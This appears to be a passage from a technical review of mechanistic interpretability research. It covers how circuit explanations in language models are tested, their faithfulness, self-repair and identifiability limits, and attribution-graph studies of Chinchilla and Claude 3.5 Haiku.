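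Large errors can also cancel out in an average. On individual prompts, the indirect object circuit's scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

Some of this sensitivity arises because different ablations test different tasks. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to include the parts that make the model produce a name at all. Replacing activations with averages preserves the effect of those parts, so the circuit only has to determine which name the model produces. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless the ablation and the measure are also specified. Differences in task don't explain the effect of the order of averaging, which changes the score while the task stays the same.

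### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three properties of an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. Any relationship means that the rest of the model still has information relevant to the task.
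- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure how much the score changes when they cut one of the added connections. Cutting a genuine connection should change it more than cutting at least 90% of these.

Researchers applied the tests to four circuits previously found in trained models and two that a program called Tracr had built into a model's weights.

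| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr: proportion of x's | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small, an ordinary language model. The induction and docstring circuits are small and come from toy models. Two failures are too few to establish that circuits from ordinary language models do worse.

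The circuits that failed the minimality test contained superfluous connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, and about 20% from the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. This fits the earlier result that ACDC needed only 68 of the 262 connections in the greater-than circuit found by hand.

The equivalence test is harder to interpret because it counts only whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt. A circuit fails if it scores slightly below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

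The more lenient tests compare a circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. The published circuits are therefore not arbitrary, though none of those from trained models meets the ideal.

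Removing the indirect object or greater-than circuit by patching in activations from corrupted prompts did more damage than removing the entire model in the same way. This did not happen with zero ablation. The result limits what anyone can conclude from the damage a removal does.

### Ordinary inputs on which a circuit fails

An explanation that does well on average could still be wrong for a group of prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such groups in three circuits. For each circuit, it paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For every pair, it patched activations from the corrupted prompt into everything outside the circuit and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's.

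| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The prompts on which the indirect object circuit does worst look ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top prediction is "Tiffany", while the circuit's is "them". The researchers note that many of the worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four involve a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a name usually given to women and the corrupted prompt has only names usually given to men, so gender could also be part of the explanation.

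Seven of the ten worst docstring cases used the same corrupted prompt, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though that word was not in the clean prompt, so important information was entering from outside the circuit.

The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the model's. Predictably, given the task, the largest divergences came from start years such as 1694, which leave few valid endings, paired with corrupted years such as 1601, which allow nearly all of them.

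One can reasonably object that this design asks more of the circuits than the original studies did. The corrupted prompts in those studies had the same place and object as the clean ones, so the circuits only had to account for the names. Mixing all the prompts also changes the place and object, and the divergence covers the whole vocabulary rather than the choice between two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso answer that the published explanation of the indirect object circuit does not depend on the place or object.

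They also repeated the test with the original pairing. The mean divergence fell to 0.59 for the indirect object circuit, 1.38 for docstrings and 0.08 for greater-than, so much of the average failure came from the harsher pairing. But the extreme failures remained. The worst indirect object case was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and in the worst cases the circuit confidently predicted the repeated name or a name from the corrupted prompt. This is better evidence against the circuit than the first test because it uses the conditions under which researchers found the circuit.

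Random sampling can bound how common bad cases are, but it can't guarantee finding the worst one. By the paper's calculation, 1,736 independent samples are enough to get an upper bound on the 99th percentile that holds with 99% probability. The remaining 1% of inputs could still contain failures of any size.

### Whether one prompt set gives one mechanism

All these tests assume that the model handles every prompt in a set the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested this assumption in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

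They first deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama, a circuit found on addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks therefore seem to use different mechanisms. Yet a circuit found on an equal mixture of the prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

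Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search had mostly combined two circuits, but the faithfulness score did not show this.

Rai and colleagues then looked inside single tasks. They wrote variants that keep the task the same but change the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, such as active and passive sentences, or two people and three. For each pair of variants, they checked whether the circuit found on one remained faithful on the other, allowing for random variation. Over all models and tasks there were 136 pairs:

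| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Repeated sequences, the task usually associated with induction heads, were the only case in which every circuit transferred. In entity binding, transfer depended heavily on the object's position in the list. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for retrieving the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about that object and 0.27 when it was about the eighth.

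Two tasks can share a mechanism even if a circuit transfers in only one direction. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for two didn't work for three, as one would expect if adding three numbers uses everything that adding two does and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms, but even their circuits had a median overlap of 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit), compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Each circuit also kept only the top 5% of connections by estimated importance, so some failures could come from the cutoff or the estimates.

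As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, and searching for a circuit in each group. In mixtures of different tasks, their clustering method separated the tasks. Within tasks, it mostly separated the prompts of all seven hard pairs, but only four of those pairs produced circuits that clearly covered different variants, compared with two when prompts were grouped at random. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. So there is good evidence that a prompt set can contain several mechanisms, but there is not yet a reliable way to separate them.

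### Self-repair

Ablation has its own problem, called self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for some of what the ablation removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads began to do the copying.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared two effects of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond.

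One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. The reason is that

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} - \text{compensation by later layers}.$$

The compensation had two sources. In the examples studied, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss.

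Suppose a layer in that range adds 2 to the right answer's logit. Ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. Ablating a layer that adds 1 and has no backup would lower it by 1, so ranking the two layers by ablation would put them in the wrong order. McGrath and colleagues discovered the effect while trying to automate ablation studies. They point out that compensation is usually incomplete, which leaves some signal for an automated search.

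Their model also undermines Wang and colleagues' suggestion that backups come from dropout, because DeepMind trained it without dropout.

Some self-repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a large term can shrink the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of self-repair to this rescaling and part to a few late neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that Rushing and Nanda concluded the process is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

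However, normalisation does not account for the documented backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for heads whose effect grows once a circuit's main heads are removed. With normalisation held fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of that growth and stood out more clearly from other heads. Removing other sets of three heads that did as much damage did not reveal the backups, so the response depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

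Backups also provide much of the repair in a larger model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Backup components contributed 0.51 of this, and the rest came from weaker copy suppression and from normalisation.

The word "repair" suggests that something switches on in response to damage. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it usually doesn't. In their account, many of the parts that seem to compensate were already pushing against the ablated part, and they push less when there is less to oppose. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the ablated part's signal, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. They propose that a later part $r$ contributes

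$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are constants. A part with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.1 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.6, for example, the part contributes −0.5 in the intact model and 0.1 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would record a gain of 0.6, although the part followed the same rule throughout.

They tested this by varying the signal in steps while four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered true-or-false questions. The response of a part that switches on should stay level until the signal reaches some threshold and then rise, whereas a counterweight's response should follow a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variation at held-out strengths, depending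 on the model. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all as counterweights.

This fits what McDougall and colleagues found about head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, which suppresses less when nothing is copying the name. But three of the ten indirect object heads did not fit, and the main experiments cover only one task and one token position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose outputs could be read as words for true or false, and such components may not be typical.

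Ablating one part at a time is misleading whichever account is right. Researchers can reduce the problem by also measuring direct effects or by ablating parts in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts.

### Models with planted circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2 Small, so when a proposed circuit fails a test, it is hard to tell whether the circuit or the test is wrong. Tracr, the tool used to create two of the circuits in Shi and colleagues' study, avoids this problem by compiling a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, so the researcher knows the algorithm in advance.

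Even so, knowing the program does not settle which connections belong in the circuit. One Tracr model computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. A connection from its input to an attention head carries information about token positions. Zeroing the connection removes that information and breaks the model, but patching in the connection's value from another prompt has no effect, because the positions are the same in every prompt.

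Conmy and colleagues counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, but they tested search methods that patch from other prompts, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the search methods use, and had all three methods score connections. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly.

Tracr models are also very unlike trained ones. They are tiny, perform only one task, and may contain whole layers that do nothing. They also don't have to represent thousands of features in the same dimensions. These differences make them an easy test for a search method.

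*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) made the models more realistic by training them. The method repeatedly swaps activations between two inputs and trains the network so that its output changes as the chosen program specifies. It also penalises the network when parts outside the planned circuit affect the output. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network. The collection includes a model with a planted circuit for indirect object identification.

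The same penalty makes these models unrealistic because it discourages backups and other helpful parts outside the circuit, which are what make GPT-2 Small hard to explain. The models can show that a search method misses parts it should have found, but they provide much less evidence that the method would work where several mechanisms overlap.

### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

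More than one circuit may qualify as an explanation of a behaviour if the only requirement is to reproduce it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this by training multi-layer perceptrons, which have no attention heads, on simple logical functions of a few on-off inputs. These networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" examined two ways of explaining a network's behaviour. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it, as most of the studies described so far do. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network whose activations correspond to the algorithm's steps. Neither gave a unique answer. With the first method, different circuits could reproduce the network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have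 several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms could match the network, and the same algorithm could match it in different places.

The interpretation of a neuron can be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, so its value is 0 when both are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. If a researcher counts any value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "at least one input is on". With a cutoff of 1.5, it computes "both inputs are on". Either reading could be one step in a logical description of the network that gives the right output on every input.

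The result depends on what counts as a valid explanation. Méloux and colleagues used criteria from the field, but stricter ones could exclude some of the candidates. In the invented case, a researcher could ask which differences in the neuron's value affect later neurons. Wang and colleagues' completeness test is also stricter, since it rejects a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate.

Logical functions of a few inputs also give researchers few ways to tell competing explanations apart. Prompts in ordinary language vary much more, so they could rule out more explanations, but a language model also has far more parts that alternative explanations could use. Rai and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) showing that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task in language models, so the problem isn't confined to tiny networks.

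Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. This is reasonable for many uses, but it is less reassuring when the goal is to learn what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because two explanations that agree on every tested prompt can disagree on a new one.

### Finding the best circuit can be intractable

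Checking every possible circuit is feasible only in tiny networks. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads alone have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether any method could find circuits efficiently without checking every subset.

They analysed many versions of the problem for multi-layer perceptrons. One is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. This is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that works for every network would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that computer scientists have failed to solve efficiently for decades. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem even harder. Many versions stay hard even when the network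 has few layers, the circuit is small, or an approximate answer is enough.

These results assume, as nearly all computer scientists believe, that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. They also concern the worst case, since the proofs construct networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce similar networks. Programs routinely solve large practical instances of other NP-hard problems, such as scheduling, because those instances have structure that the worst cases lack. Edge pruning's circuits in CodeLlama-13B are evidence that useful circuits, at least, can sometimes be found.

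Without a guarantee, a researcher can't tell whether a smaller or more complete circuit exists. A full completeness test of the indirect object circuit would cover all $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) subsets of its 26 heads, and run both the circuit and the model on many prompts for each.

Some more modest goals are tractable. Adolfi and colleagues prove that one can efficiently find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one part whose removal would break it. Such a circuit could still contain many unnecessary parts, so this property is much weaker than minimality, but the usual search methods don't guarantee it.

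### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging how well someone understands a network by what they can prove about its performance. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input, and a shorter proof with a stronger guarantee shows better understanding. This standard doesn't depend on ablations or sampled prompts.

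They tested the idea on one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP layer, trained to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are $64^4$ possible lists, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works.

The network's algorithm is to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. A proof can use this by checking separately that larger numbers get more attention and that the head copies what it attends to. These checks involve pairs or triples of numbers rather than whole lists, and there are only $64^3$ triples, about 262,000. For everything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst. The result is a number $b$ for which

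$$b \le \text{accuracy over all possible inputs}.$$

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. But shortening a proof tended to loosen the bound.

The main obstacle is small, patternless errors in the weights. Suppose an explanation treats 64 terms as noise, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If the terms are independent, they mostly cancel, and their sum is usually less than 1 in size. But a short proof can't check each one, so it has to allow for a sum as large as 6.4. In a deeper network, these allowances would build up from layer to layer until the guarantee was too weak to be useful.

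A weak bound therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, since the explanation may describe what the network nearly always does. The approach also requires precise definitions of the right answer and of which inputs count. Both exist for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most of what a language model does. Within those limits, a compact proof rules out a good average with an unknown number of bad failures behind it, which is what uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in the indirect object circuit.

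## Circuits traced in large and deployed models

Proofs and exhaustive tests are practical only for tiny networks. In models that people use, researchers have had to rely on patching and attention patterns or, since 2025, on a second network that imitates part of the model in more readable units.

### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied existing circuit analysis methods to the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. They used exam questions with four options labelled A to D. This version picks the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version does so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. The smaller model also failed on made-up questions that only asked which option matched a given token, so it seems unable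 to get from an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only how the larger model does this step, not how it knows the answer.

Of Chinchilla's 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 supplied 80% of the direct push towards the right letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. The 45 parts were 13 MLP layers and 32 heads, and the heads fell roughly into four groups:

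- Correct-letter heads attend from the last position to the right letter and raise its logit.
- Uniform heads spread their attention over all four letters.
- Single-letter heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right.
- Amplification heads, late in the network, seem to strengthen information that is already there.

The content gatherers, whose name Merullo and colleagues later borrowed, are further back. They carry information from the text of the right answer to the last position, where the correct-letter heads use it to choose a letter. Each letter comes before its answer text, and the model reads from left to right, so the position of the letter "B" can't hold information about what option B says. The model therefore probably chooses an answer first and then looks up its letter.

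Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct-letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the compressed heads should work with any labels.

Changing the punctuation between options, or removing the introduction to the question, made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, as measured by the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently combine "nth item in a list" with something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' algorithm in a few lines of pseudocode, but warn that its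 variable names are correct only to a first approximation. They think the details it omits would matter for unusual inputs, such as options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

The methods for locating important parts worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, although nobody could explain why the two parts with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Working out what information the parts pass on was much harder, even for a step as simple as choosing a letter.

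### From a model to an attribution graph

An attention head or MLP layer does many unrelated jobs, so it is a poor unit for describing what information is moving. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic that uses learned features instead. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Ameisen and colleagues call Haiku a frontier model, though it was the company's lightweight model at the time.

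The method starts with a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the imitated MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

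$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} a^{k},$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the real output, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, give shorter descriptions of a model's computation. A model often strengthens the same information over several layers, and separate transcoders for each layer would show this as a chain of near-identical features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. But the model may actually use such a chain, and then the shorter description gets its mechanism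 wrong.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. A transcoder with 10 million features for a smaller, 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder's imitations gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors in early layers also feed into later ones, so a modest error in each layer can change the answer.

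To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each imitated output and the real one, and add it back as an "error node". They also freeze each head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ and the factors that rescale the stream at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output on this prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

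With attention and rescaling frozen, features affect one another linearly. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its contribution to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t},$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The contributions to a feature add up to its input before the threshold. As an invented example, suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.4 from a "Dallas" feature (activation 2, weight 0.7), 0.3 from a "state" feature, and −0.2 from an error node. The total is 1.5, so if its threshold is 1, the Texas feature becomes active. Without the Dallas feature the total would be 0.1 and it would stay off.

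Computing these contributions for every active feature gives an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt of which features influenced which others and the output. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rescale the absolute edge weights into each node to sum to 1, collect them in a matrix $A$, and add up the influence along paths of every length:

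$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

They then keep the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. On one acronym prompt, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for the 55-node graph produced by the default setting.

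People then label each feature by hand, mainly by looking at texts on which it is active, and manually group features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the relevant part of the word is its first letter, D. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically, for example by clustering those with similar outputs or connections, but none of these methods produced all the groupings they needed.

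The finished graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it in the original model. The researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The checks on features before a chosen layer are weaker than they look, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to that layer, which guarantees that those features respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the original model's output as the most important evidence.

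### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph that Lindsey and colleagues computed, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path to the answer than this two-step route.

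Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and Austin features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features almost unchanged. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led the model to complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

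The most informative test replaces the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found features for California where the first graph had features for Texas. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some needed much stronger activations.

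This is good evidence that the model can use a representation of the state to find the capital. It is weaker evidence of how much the model's answer normally depends on that representation, because the intervention overrides the features and leaves the shortcut in place.

### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They affected the intermediate words as well as the last one. For example, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which led into a comparison with a rabbit, and when they were suppressed, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

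The researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds its last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. That fits the account, but suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning the last digit should have been 2, from 6 + 6.

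These results partly reconcile the two accounts of addition described earlier. Ameisen and colleagues found features much like the simple rules that Nikankin and colleagues identified, with rules about the inputs feeding into rules about the sum. They also found rough and precise versions of Kantamneni and Tegmark's Clock method, but some important features, such as those for sums that start with 9, don't fit a description in terms of circles.

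The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a list of academic references, where it helped the model predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count the years since 1959. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is unusually good evidence that one part serves the same purpose in different tasks, because the researchers predicted the new answer from the feature's role in plain arithmetic.

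### How much of the model the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they acknowledge that this is hard to quantify. They also acknowledge that they chose the published examples from the successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One cause of failure is the error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with its letters scrambled, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognised that it should refuse. The transcoder is likely to imitate the model badly on text unlike its training data, though such unusual text is where one might most want an explanation.

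Another cause is that a graph normally includes only active features. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers, a researcher may need to know why the declining features are off, but those features don't appear in the graph unless the researcher thinks to add them.

Predictions from the graphs also become less reliable over long distances in the network. The replacement and original models responded similarly one layer after an intervention, but their responses diverged significantly over later layers. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model.

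A graph for one prompt is also narrower than a circuit for a task. For example, Haiku can give the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Features can also be more specific than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku continues with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. Many features raise the logit of "during", each in only some contexts.

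One way to generalise is to study the fixed connections between features, which don't depend on the prompt. The direct connection from $s$ to $t$ is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

with the sum over the layers between them. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large $V_{st}$ that has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable map of addition by keeping only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. For most other behaviours, they found the fixed connections hard to understand.

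### Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of a single mechanism in a deployed model. It explains how Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as an old email or a court judgment. Suppose each line holds up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

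The input doesn't state the line width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines, count the characters so far in the current line, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested the model on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it placed line breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

Counting starts in the first layer. Several heads attend to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then gradually shift their attention to more recent ones. The amount of attention left on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. In effect, the heads multiply that number by the average token length, about four characters, and then adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter. Each head covers a different range. Five heads in the first layer together predict the character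 count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (where 1 would be perfect), and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model represents the character count as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features mark overlapping stretches of this curve, and one of them is active from about 35 to 55 characters. The twisting keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in few dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either very close together or spread over a very large range of values, and giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions.

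To find out how close the line is to its limit, the model compares two such curves. Let $c_i$ be the vector for a current count of $i$, and $w_k$ the vector stored at the previous line break for a width of $k$. In what Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head, the query and key matrices rotate the curves so that the attention score

$$(W_Q c_i) \cdot (W_K w_k)$$

is largest when $k$ is slightly greater than $i$. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. One such head isn't enough, since its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Other heads use different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values that matter.

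Finally, the model combines the number of characters remaining, $i$, with the length of the likely next word, $j$. It represents them in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits ($j \le i$) from those where it doesn't. On real data, a classifier using three dimensions scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen other token 91% of the time.

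Gurnee and colleagues tested the count representation by removing its dimensions, which substantially harmed the model's performance only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they replaced the count with the average representation of other counts, and changing six dimensions was enough to alter the model's decision about the line break. This is much stronger causal evidence than Hanna and colleagues had for the ordered years in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues then used their account to construct "visual illusions", strings of characters that divert particular heads and disrupt the model's estimate of its position.

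The study doesn't establish how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines into a width. It might use the longest, or an average that favours recent lines. The approach also took researchers a lot of time, and it suits quantities that people already know how to measure, such as a character count. A concept like "harmful request" has no obvious scale along which to look for a curve.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried patching and training detectors without an attribution graph, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities other than those the model represents. They found the right ones by using the graph. They suggest that the mechanism may be so clean because the task is natural for a language model and Haiku is good at it.

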